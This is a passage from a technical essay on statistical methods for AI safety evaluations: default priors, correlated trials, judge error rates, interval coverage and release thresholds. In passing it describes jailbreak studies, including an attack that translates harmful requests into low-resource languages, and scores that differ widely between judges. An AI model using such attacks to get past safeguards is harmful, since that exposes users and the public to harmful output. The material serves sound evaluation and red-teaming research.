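The statistician José Bernardo, who developed a widely used generalization of the Jeffreys prior, answers the criticism in a published dialogue, *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997). In his view, a default posterior answers a "what if" question about what one could conclude if the data dominated one's prior knowledge. A different experiment changes the question, so the prior may change too.

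*Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) gives a more specific reason. If a default prior reflects how informative the data is expected to be at each failure rate, it should rise more steeply as the rate approaches zero when testing continues until a failure, because low rates then produce longer tests. The paper takes this as evidence against the likelihood principle.

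Sun and Berger simulated tests that stop at the second event when the true rate is 10%. A lower 5% limit should exceed the true rate in 5% of tests. It did so in 11.4% of tests with the Jeffreys prior for a fixed number of trials, and in 5.2% with the prior for the actual design. When tests stopped at the 30th event, the figures were 6.2% and 5.1%. When the true rate was 90% and tests stopped at the second event, both figures were close to zero, far from the 5% target, because the number of trials, N, then takes only a few values.

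These replies support the ordinary Jeffreys prior more strongly than they support its square. Bernardo says the first requirement for any default prior should be that it gives a proper posterior from a minimum-size sample. Of the two priors, only the ordinary one meets this requirement when a test stops at the first failure.

De Heide and Grünwald take a position between the two camps in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017). They agree that stopping rules are irrelevant to a Bayesian whose prior expresses real beliefs. To test whether the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior does so, they propose a bet that anyone who believed it should accept. The bet pays 11 cents if the true rate is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 and loses 100 cents if it is between 0.49 and 0.51. They asked Bayesians who were willing to use that prior for testing, and most refused the bet. They conclude that default priors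 are tools that need instructions for use. They accept Beta(1/2, 1/2) for hypothesis tests with a fixed sample size but not with more complicated stopping rules.

#### The frequentist position

Frequentists do not accept the likelihood principle because they judge a procedure by its results over repeated evaluations, and the stopping rule is part of the procedure. Bias is also defined over repeated evaluations, so testers who want an unbiased estimate must reject the principle. The last row of the table shows that no estimate based on the totals can be unbiased under both plans, because the estimate for the same log would have to be both 5% and 0%.

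A count of failures and trials is therefore not enough to calculate such an estimate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report their stopping rules, but a paper's experiments may not have followed the rule in its definitions. For example, Menon and Cheng define a run as ending at the first success, yet they report that their runs of PAIR, an attack in which one model rewrites prompts to break another, used the full budget of 20 iterations.

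*Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* argues for ignoring stopping rules. Cutting a long chain of trials into pieces doesn't change the trials, and the log-likelihoods of the pieces add up to that of the whole chain. Combining many experiments through their likelihoods therefore gives the right answer in the long run, whatever simple rule ended each one. For pass/fail trials with a common failure rate, this means adding up the failures and the attempts. In a large benchmark of a thousand runs that each stop at the first failure, the pooled estimate averages 1.001% when the true rate is 1%, while the thousand separate estimates average 4.65%.

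## What if the trials are not independent or not alike?

If testers repeat the same prompts, the raw proportion of failures stays unbiased but is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent trials. Mistakes in judging the results cause bias. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of passes, a system with a true failure rate of 1% will appear to fail about 3% of the time, however many trials the testers run. The squared Jeffreys prior solves neither problem, and simulations give only mixed evidence that it helps in the regression models evaluators now use for grouped trials.

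### Repeated attempts on the same prompts

Suppose testers pick prompts at random from a large population and make m attempts on each. Each prompt has its own failure rate, and p is now the average of those rates across the population. An attempt on a randomly chosen prompt fails with probability p, so k/n is still an unbiased estimate of p. The Haldane posterior mean equals k/n, so it is unbiased too.

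The variance changes because attempts on the same prompt tend to fail or pass together. Let ρ be the correlation between two such attempts. It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. One attempt has variance p(1 − p), and two attempts on the same prompt have covariance ρp(1 − p). A prompt contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so with n trials in total the variance of the raw proportion is

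[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of trials, n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If some prompts have more attempts than others, the average number per prompt is a reasonable substitute for m.

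The table shows four ways to spend 100 trials when the average failure rate is 10% and ρ is 0.25.

| Prompts × attempts | Design effect | Effective trials | Standard deviation of k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 20 × 5 | 2 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 10 × 10 | 3.25 | 31 | 5.4 points |
| 5 × 20 | 5.75 | 17 | 7.2 points |

If 10 of the 100 trials in the third row fail, an analyst who ignores the grouping will report the Jeffreys posterior Beta(10.5, 90.5), with a mean of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. But the estimate's actual standard deviation between evaluations is about 5.4 points. By a normal approximation, the analyst's 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 72% of the time.

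One remedy is to shrink the data to 3.1 failures in 30.8 trials before adding the prior. This raises the posterior standard deviation to 5.5 points, which is about right. But it also raises the mean to 11.3%, because the prior's imaginary half-failure now has about three times as much weight. With the Haldane prior, the posterior mean is 10% with either count, and the standard deviation rises from 3.0 to 5.3 points. The Haldane prior therefore keeps the mean unbiased when trials are grouped, but the analyst still has to correct the standard deviation.

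Each additional attempt at the same prompt adds less information than the one before. However large m becomes, one prompt provides no more information than 1/ρ independent trials, which is four when ρ is 0.25.

Correlations this large occur in practice. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the correlation within prompts was 0.258. With about 20 runs of each prompt, the 2,400 trials gave as much information as 407 independent ones. In Anthropic's browser test, all the successful attempts without safeguards fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios. A Beta distribution of failure rates that reproduces these results has an even higher correlation, about 0.6, which makes the 1,290 attempts equivalent to about 200 independent ones.

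Grouping can also help when two systems face the same prompts. Hard prompts raise both failure rates, so much of this variation cancels in the difference. *Who Gets Named* therefore does not apply the design effect to comparisons between models, because it would raise the estimated variance when sharing prompts lowers it. In the example with ten attempts on each of ten prompts, suppose the two systems have equal failure rates on each prompt. The estimated difference then has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, compared with 7.6 if each system had faced its own random set of prompts.

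#### When no attempt fails

Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at the 5% level, assuming the trials are approximately independent. With 520 independent trials at a 1% rate, the chance of no failures is 0.5%. If the 520 trials are instead five attempts on each of 104 prompts, and failure rates vary across prompts according to a Beta distribution with a correlation of 0.6 between attempts on the same prompt, the chance is 13%. Seeing no failures would then not rule out a 1% rate at the 5% level.

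The effective number of trials is only a rough guide here because it matches the variance of the failure count, not the probability that the count is zero. The formula gives 153 trials, which would have a 21% chance of no failures instead of 13%.

A test with no failures also gives no information about ρ, because every prompt has the same count of zero. That could mean that all prompts have a similar low failure rate, or that the sample missed a few dangerous ones. Testers therefore have to take ρ from earlier tests or treat each prompt as a single trial, as Anthropic did with its scenarios.

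### The benchmark or the population behind it?

The design effect assumes that testers want to know about prompts beyond the ones they tried. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in that set.

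The same data estimate the two targets with different precision. In the example with ten attempts on each of ten prompts, the raw proportion has a standard deviation of 5.4 points as an estimate of the population's failure rate. Its standard deviation is about 2.6 points as an estimate of the average rate on those ten prompts, because the choice of prompts no longer adds error. The formula for 100 independent, identical trials gives 3.0 points, which is wrong for both targets.

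Testers can average the results for each prompt and then calculate a standard error from the spread of those averages. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In such a model, each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a common distribution. NIST reports that the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages and had narrower intervals, but required more assumptions. The summary does not mention a prior. A mixed model does not need one, because maximum likelihood can estimate the parameters of the difficulty distribution.

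The models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Results on the table task varied more between questions but were more consistent on each question. They therefore have a higher ρ, so repeating a question would add less information on the table task than on the fallacy task.

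The beta-binomial model is a simpler alternative that works with failure rates directly. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit mixtures of up to four Beta distributions by maximum likelihood and choose how many to use with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. With five attempts on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, partly because the intervals allow for the small number of problems. Tironi and colleagues assume that attempts on the same problem are independent once its success rate is fixed, which would not hold for an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

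Models on the log-odds scale can also lead an analyst to underestimate the average failure rate. Suppose the typical prompt has a failure rate of 1%, or log-odds of −4.6, and the log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. The average failure rate is then 4.4%, because the few dangerous prompts raise the average much more than the safe ones lower it. An analyst who converts the model's overall log-odds straight into a rate will report 1%. Small samples don't cause this error, so no bias-removing prior corrects it.

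### The priors in HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES is fully Bayesian. Luettgau and colleagues use it to estimate success rates for models, subject areas and tasks, with intervals at each level. Groups at the same level share a common distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average, an approach called partial pooling.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the scores for the two subjects. These overall figures reflect different mixes of subjects, so testers have to decide which mix they care about before they can call either figure biased.

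HiBayES does not use Jeffreys-type priors. In its first example, the overall log-odds have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the spread between subjects has a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal curve) with scale 0.1. The software samples from the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which uses the slope of the posterior to choose its steps. It runs four chains so that analysts can check whether the chains agree.

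Luettgau and colleagues call these priors mildly informative, which is fair for success rates of 47% or 84%, but they are very informative for rare failures. A failure rate of 1% is 4.6 standard deviations from the centre of the overall prior, so the prior gives rates below 1% a probability of about two in a million. If an analyst used this prior alone for a single group and saw 0 failures in 20 trials, the posterior mean failure rate would be 11%, compared with 4.5% for the uniform prior and 2.4% for the Jeffreys prior.

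The prior on the spread can be even stronger. If the log-odds of different groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, the common distribution carries 100 units of information about each group, while 20 trials carry at most 5. Two attack types with 1 and 10 failures in 20 trials each would then get nearly identical estimates. The coding and reasoning results differ by about 1.8 on the log-odds scale, and the model could recover that difference only because it had thousands of answers.

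These problems come from the default values, not from multilevel modelling. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting a model. An analyst of rare failures who did this with the defaults would see far too many failures in the simulated data.

They also found that a beta-binomial version fitted better than an ordinary binomial one on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Most agents either passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten. This pattern makes ρ large, so extra attempts at the same task add almost no information.

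### Does the squared Jeffreys prior help in regression?

In logistic regression, the squared Jeffreys prior should remove the first-order bias of every coefficient's posterior mean, but it made little difference in the 1,000 small datasets that Miyata and Yanagimoto simulated. The table compares their results for the coefficient of −1.25 with the theory's approximate predictions, which come from averaging the first-order formula over the simulation's distribution of predictors.

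| Prior | Predicted bias | Average bias in the simulation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Jeffreys | 0 | −0.878 | 2.195 |
| Jeffreys | −0.22 | −0.925 | 2.529 |
| Flat | −0.44 | −0.910 | 2.212 |

The three biases were nearly equal, although theory predicts a ratio of 0:1:2. The biases for the other two coefficients were also nearly equal, at 68% to 71% of the true value for the coefficient of 0.75 and 51% to 56% for the coefficient of 0.2. The squared prior had the smallest bias for all three coefficients, which Miyata and Yanagimoto take as confirmation that it performs well.

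The evidence for the squared prior's advantage is weak, because its lead on the first coefficient is only 0.03 to 0.05, while each average has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08. If all three priors were applied to the same 1,000 datasets, the gaps could be more reliable than these standard errors suggest. Even so, a prior that is supposed to remove the leading bias reduced it by only about 4% compared with the flat prior.

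#### Separation and sampling problems

Large-sample theory predicts a standard deviation of about 0.55 for the first coefficient, a quarter of what the simulation found. A few extreme runs could explain the difference. If 1% of runs missed by 20 in the same direction, those runs alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 and move the average by 0.2.

Such runs can result from separation, which occurs when some combination of predictors perfectly divides the failures from the passes. Making the coefficients larger then always improves the fit, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. With a flat prior the posterior is improper, like the Haldane posterior after 0 failures, and any mean that software reports is arbitrary. Almost separated datasets give finite but very large estimates.

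The sampling method could have made this worse. Miyata and Yanagimoto started each chain at the maximum likelihood estimate and took 10,000 random-walk steps. In a separated dataset, that estimate would be whatever large number the optimizer stopped at. If the steps were small, the chains might never have reached plausible values, and the results under the three priors would have been similar because the chains started at the same point. This would explain why the biases are so alike, but it is a guess, since the paper reports neither a check for separation nor diagnostics for the chains.

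#### Regression with rare failures

Separation usually occurs when failures are rare. Suppose testers try two types of attack 20 times each, with true success rates of 1% and 20%. In a regression with an indicator for attack type, the true coefficient is the difference in log-odds, 3.21. The weaker attack never succeeds in about 82% of such evaluations, so the maximum likelihood estimate is usually infinite and the posterior under a flat prior is usually improper.

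The squared Jeffreys prior always gives a finite estimate. In this model it is equivalent to a separate uniform prior on each success rate, so the exact bias follows from the earlier formula for the log-odds. The log-odds estimate is almost unbiased for the stronger attack but too high by 1.20 on average for the weaker one. The coefficient therefore averages 2.01 instead of the true 3.21. A coefficient of 2.01 implies that the stronger attack multiplies the odds of success by about 7, when the true factor is about 25.

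This bias is towards zero, whereas the bias in the simulation was away from zero. A prior that removes the first-order term of the bias can still leave errors in either direction, depending on how many failures the testers see and how those failures are spread across the values of the predictors.

#### Estimating variation from few groups

Sakai and colleagues ran a more careful simulation of a multilevel model. They generated 10,000 datasets for each number of groups, from 10 to 1,000, with five measurements per group. They estimated regression coefficients and the variance between and within groups. The theory here treats the number of groups as the sample size, because the number of measurements per group stays fixed at five.

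For this model, the bias-removing prior is the square of the Jeffreys prior for the two variances. In both settings tested, it gave less bias than the Jeffreys prior for the variance between groups, but the Jeffreys prior was sometimes better for the variance within groups. The choice of prior made little difference to the regression coefficients. The bias-removing prior had slightly smaller mean squared errors for the variances, but the Jeffreys prior's 95% intervals tended to have coverage closer to 95%.

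A better estimate of the variance between groups would be useful, because that variance and the variance within groups determine ρ, and therefore the effective number of trials. However, Sakai and colleagues simulated normally distributed measurements. Five such measurements always give some information about the spread within a group, but five passes give almost none. The result may carry over to benchmark scores averaged over many questions, but it is of little use for ten prompts with one failure among them.

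A third prior in the simulation, with fixed informative distributions for both variances, was more sensitive to the true values. HiBayES's half-normal priors carry a similar risk when there are few groups.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these methods assume that testers know which trials failed. In practice a keyword rule or another language model often decides. Let TPR be the judge's true positive rate, the share of real failures it flags, and FPR its false positive rate, the share of passes it wrongly flags. Nguyen and colleagues give the rate that the judge reports on average as

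p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

With p = 1%, TPR = 90% and FPR = 2%, the expected reported failure rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the reported failures are false. With more trials, the estimate converges on 2.9% rather than the true 1%. The Haldane prior gives an unbiased estimate of the 2.9% rate. With 20 trials, the Jeffreys posterior mean would average 5.1%, because the Jeffreys prior adds its own upward bias.

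False positives matter most when failures are rare, because almost all trials are passes that the judge could mistake for failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the relative bias grows in proportion to the false positive rate divided by the true rate. If 0.1% of items break the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate.

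#### The same attacks at 96% and 2.7%

An October 2026 study of jailbreak benchmarks by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much results can differ between judges. They tried eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword rule, which counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a language model that followed written scoring criteria. The attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and last under the model judge.

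A likely reason is that a response can avoid refusal phrases without helping anyone. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses merely translated the request back into English. If the model judge were always right, the keyword rule would have wrongly flagged at least 140 of the 146 unsuccessful cases, a false positive rate of 96%. But Nguyen and colleagues did not measure either judge's error rates against independent labels, and they point out that judges can also disagree because they define success differently.

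Repeated attempts increase the chance that a request is wrongly counted as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then with 50 attempts per request, 39.5% of requests will look like successful attacks even if none succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without changing it. The keyword rule found at least one success for every request, and the model judge found at least one for 50% of them. An informal manual review found at least one for about 42%.

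#### Correcting for a known error rate

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for p. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

(reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The corrected estimate is exactly unbiased when the judge's error rates are known, but it is noisy. In the running example, its standard deviation is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a perfect judge. It can also be negative. With 20 trials, 56% of evaluations have no reported failures, and in those cases the corrected estimate is −2.3%.

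No prior on p can reproduce this correction, because the correction can give a negative estimate and a posterior mean cannot. The corrected proportion is also the only unbiased estimate based on the number of reported failures, so the posterior mean is biased under every prior.

The squared Jeffreys prior still removes the first-order term, but it leaves a large error in small samples. With this judge, the reported rate is q = 0.02 + 0.88p, and the information about p is 0.88²/(q(1 − q)). At p = 0 this is about 40 instead of infinite, so the squared Jeffreys prior becomes a proper distribution. After no reported failures in 20 trials, the posterior mean is 3.1%. Every other result gives a higher estimate, so at a true rate of 1%, every 20-trial evaluation overestimates p by at least a factor of three.

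Testers rarely know the error rates exactly. If they estimate the false positive rate from 100 human-labelled passes, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which adds an error of about 1.6 points to the corrected failure rate. More trials of the system do not reduce that error. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 labelled passes. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labels for estimating this kind of error, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

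A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for customer-transaction agents and found that the judge caught only about 18% to 22% of defect patterns. If that judge reports a failure rate of 10%, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's false positive rate. A reported rate of 0% gives no bound on the true rate without independent human labels, so neither the rule of three nor a Jeffreys limit would be valid for the system's real failures.

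Asking the same judge again helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from language models on VerifyBench, a benchmark for checking answers. The correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even if the judge's ratings were independent, averaging them would remove only its random errors, not consistent ones such as always mistaking a translated request for a successful attack.

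## Should a safety evaluation aim for an unbiased estimate?

An unbiased estimate is useful if other people will average it with many others and can't see the counts behind it. A release decision usually depends on a single evaluation, so an upper limit on the failure rate is more useful for it than any point estimate. When failures are very rare, even the upper limit may be too loose to help, and testers then need information that no default prior can supply.

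### Averages over many categories

Suppose a benchmark has 100 categories with 20 trials each, and the true failure rate is 1% in every category. The 100 Jeffreys posterior means average 3.3%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The true rate is 11 standard errors away, so a reader who trusts the error bar will wrongly reject it. The raw proportions average 1.0%, with about the same standard error.

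This is the best argument for unbiased estimates, but it applies only when people average the estimates instead of adding up the counts. The counts add up to about 20 failures in 2,000 trials, and an estimate from that total with a single Jeffreys prior has a bias of only 0.02 percentage points.

A joint model works too, and it can also improve the estimate for each category. Give every category the prior Beta(cm, c(1 − m)), where m is the pooled failure rate of the whole benchmark and c is the prior's weight in trials. A category with k failures in n trials then has the posterior mean (cm + k)/(c + n). Across categories k averages nm, by the definition of m, so the posterior means average

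(cm + nm) / (c + n) = m.

The prior pulls each category's estimate towards the benchmark's own average instead of towards 50%, so the upward and downward pulls cancel. The overall estimate is therefore the pooled raw proportion, which is unbiased whatever weight the analyst chooses.

The case for an unbiased estimate is stronger when a reader combines estimates from many reports and has only the estimates. Even then, anyone who knows n and the prior can recover the failure count k from a Jeffreys estimate by multiplying it by n + 1 and subtracting 1/2. Publishing k and n removes most of the need for an unbiased headline estimate.

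### One evaluation and one decision

A developer deciding whether to release a system has one evaluation to go on. The raw proportion of failures is unbiased only because, over many evaluations, occasional high estimates balance the many zeros, and a developer whose one evaluation gave a zero never sees those high estimates.

Errors in the two directions also have different costs. Overstating the failure rate may delay a safe release, while understating it may let a dangerous system out. Squared error treats the two alike. Suppose instead that each percentage point of understatement costs u and each point of overstatement costs v. If the analyst reports a, raising a slightly saves u per point if the true rate p is above a, and costs v per point if p is below it. The expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

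u × P(p > a) = v × P(p < a), so P(p < a) = u / (u + v).

The best estimate under this loss is therefore a posterior quantile, not the posterior mean. If the loss weights understatement and overstatement equally, the best estimate is the median. If it weights understatement 19 times as heavily as overstatement, the best estimate is the 95% quantile, which is also the one-sided 95% upper limit. The table gives the best estimates under the Jeffreys prior.

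| Cost of understating : overstating | Posterior quantile | After 0 failures in 20 | After 1 failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 6.5% | 14.6% |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | 9.0% | 18.0% |

Quantiles are also the same on every scale, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the failure rate and its log-odds.

The posterior mean is still useful for calculating expected damage. If every failure does the same damage, the expected damage over a million uses is a million times the posterior mean times the damage per failure. But the decision-maker has to believe the prior used in this calculation. Believable priors are proper, and a proper prior practically always gives a biased posterior mean, so unbiasedness is the wrong goal here as well.

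### Why release decisions need an upper limit

Many release criteria are thresholds, such as a failure rate below 1%. A point estimate below the threshold is weak evidence that the system meets it. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 2%, and testers approve it if the observed proportion of failures in 20 trials is below 1%. They will approve it 67% of the time.

If they instead require the exact one-sided 95% upper limit to be below 1%, they need 299 trials without a failure. The same system would pass that test 0.2% of the time, but a system with a true rate of 0.1% would fail it 26% of the time. Testers can reduce that risk by planning a longer test that allows at most two failures in 628 trials. A system with a 1% failure rate would still have only a 5% chance of passing, while one with a 0.1% rate would pass 97% of the time.

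### How often do intervals contain the true rate?

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which it contains the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation, drawing 100 true success rates and generating 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials. Intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 trials, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also contained it too rarely.

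Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage, was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

The Bayesian result is less impressive than it looks because the main test drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which was also the prior. When the two match, a 95% posterior interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate in 95% of simulations on average, at any sample size. Only about one in a hundred simulated systems had a failure rate below 1%, so this average reveals little about rare failures.

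When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide with little data. They also tested fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, so the lowest fixed failure rate was 5%. The table gives the exact coverage of 95% two-sided intervals at a failure rate of 1%.

| Interval | Coverage, 20 trials | Coverage, 100 trials | Upper end after 0 failures in 20 |
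|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 18% | 63% | 0% |
| Wilson | 98% | 92% | 16.1% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 98% | 98% | 16.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 82% | 92% | 16.1% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 98% | 98% | 11.7% |

With 20 trials, the uniform-prior interval misses the true rate of 1% whenever there is a failure, because a single failure moves its lower end to 1.2%. This error is on the cautious side. Of these methods, only the normal approximation ever puts the upper end below 1% with 20 or 100 trials. When there are no failures, its upper end is 0%, which is an error on the dangerous side.

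The Jeffreys interval does well here partly by luck. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, its coverage with 20 trials drops to 90%. Testers who need guaranteed coverage at every failure rate should use the exact interval, although it is wider.

### Testing whether a failure or capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers choose a threshold p₀ and try to rule out every rate at or above it. In an exact test, they calculate the probability of k or fewer successes in n trials at the rate p₀, and conclude that the true rate is lower if this probability is at most 5%. For k = 0 and p₀ = 1%, this is the 299-trial rule. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power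 for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

An exact test of fixed length allows only one look at the data. Suppose testers approve a system if it has no failures in 299 trials, and otherwise keep testing and approve it if it has at most one failure in 473 trials or at most two in 628. Each rule alone has a 5% chance of approving a system that fails 1% of the time, but together they have a 9.3% chance.

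Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential procedure avoids this problem. It builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible failure rates after every trial. If 1% is unacceptable and 0.1% is acceptable, each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides them by 10. Testers approve the system when the product of these factors reaches 20 and reject it when the product falls to 1/20. Approval takes 332 trials if there are no failures, and one failure requires about 254 more passes.

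In this example, a system with a true rate of 0.1% needs about 420 trials on average, a third fewer than the 628 in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

Testers also correct for testing several capabilities at once. With ten capabilities, the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, lowers the permitted chance of error for each from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the number of trials required without a failure from 299 to 528 per capability. Testers need this correction if they publish a separate verdict on each capability, but not if they approve a system only when it passes all ten tests, because an unsafe system would still have to pass the test for the capability that makes it unsafe.

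When developers fix the fault behind a failure, keeping the whole record and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright for this.

New kinds of failure need a different bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will produce a type of failure testers have not yet seen. The bound remains valid however often testers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checks. The bound excludes types of failure already seen, so failures can still be common when it is low.

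#### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur audited eight suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to support a claim that the harm rate is below 1% if the model gives no harmful responses. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

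It is harder to show that a new model is safer than an old one. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model. The suites' power ranges from 15% to 59%.

The audit covers the suites' sizes, not their results, and Kaur assumed the harm rates. Clean results on XSTest or SafetyBench would not bound the rate of harmful responses, because XSTest's 250 safe prompts test for needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench differ measurably from ordinary user queries, although the comparison didn't include real attacks.

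Kaur derives the strength of evidence needed from the losses that errors cause. Releasing the system is worthwhile if the odds that it is unsafe are below the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from an unsafe release. If the loss from an unsafe release is 100 times as large and the odds start even, a test with no failures must lower the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. If the acceptable rate is 0.1%, 509 are enough, so the number of prompts needed depends heavily on the rate testers call acceptable.

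A trial by skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a fixed prompt. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one unsuccessful campaign raises the odds that a system is acceptable by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% equally well. But the campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, and testers have to measure its success rate on systems known to be unsafe.

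### Priors built from earlier systems

Default priors contain no facts about the system. Results from an earlier version do, and analysts can give them a reduced weight. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the power prior, which counts each old trial as a fraction λ of a new one. With a negligible starting prior, the posterior mean is

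(k + λk₀) / (n + λn₀),

where k₀ and n₀ are the old failures and trials. Suppose the old version failed 4 times in 400 trials and the new one 0 times in 20. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.4/60, or 0.7%.

This prior is risky because the new version may be worse. If its true failure rate is 5%, the estimate averages 2.3%. Unlike the default priors, this one would understate the rate when the system had become more dangerous.

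*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists mixing the informative prior with a noninformative one as a safeguard for such cases. Suppose the analyst gives half the weight to a Beta(0.4, 39.6) prior based on the old results and half to a uniform prior. After 3 failures in 20 trials, the weight on the old results falls to one-eighth and the estimated failure rate is 16.6%. It would be 5.7% if the analyst had used only the prior based on the old results.

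The safeguard works only if the conflict shows up in the data. A system with a 5% failure rate has no failures in 36% of 20-trial evaluations, and in those evaluations the mixed prior gives an estimate of 0.9%.

Real benchmark results also favour priors with little weight. When Ergun and colleagues increased the weight of their prior from 2 trials to 8 and then 32, the error score rose from 0.200 to 0.209 and then 0.229. Success rates in their data averaged about 50%, so the experiment does not test priors for rare failures.

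#### The least favourable prior

Some safety engineers worry that default priors can understate failure rates, even though these priors bias estimates of low failure rates upward. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a uniform or Jeffreys prior may introduce "dangerously optimistic bias" when failures are rare or absent. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a complete prior usually contains unjustified assumptions.

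The bias here is overconfidence that a system meets its target. For example, the Jeffreys prior gives a 2% probability to failure rates below 0.1%. After 299 clean trials, it gives a 98.6% probability that the rate is below 1%. If an assessor can justify only that initial 2%, the least favourable prior puts the 2% at a failure rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 98% just above 1%. After the same 299 trials, the probability that the rate is below 1% is only 24%. The other 75 percentage points came from the shape of the Jeffreys prior.

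*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method, conservative Bayesian inference, to autonomous vehicles. The method is useful only if assessors have real prior evidence. If they could justify a 90% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, the 299 failure-free trials would raise the guaranteed confidence to 99.3%.

### Making rare failures more common

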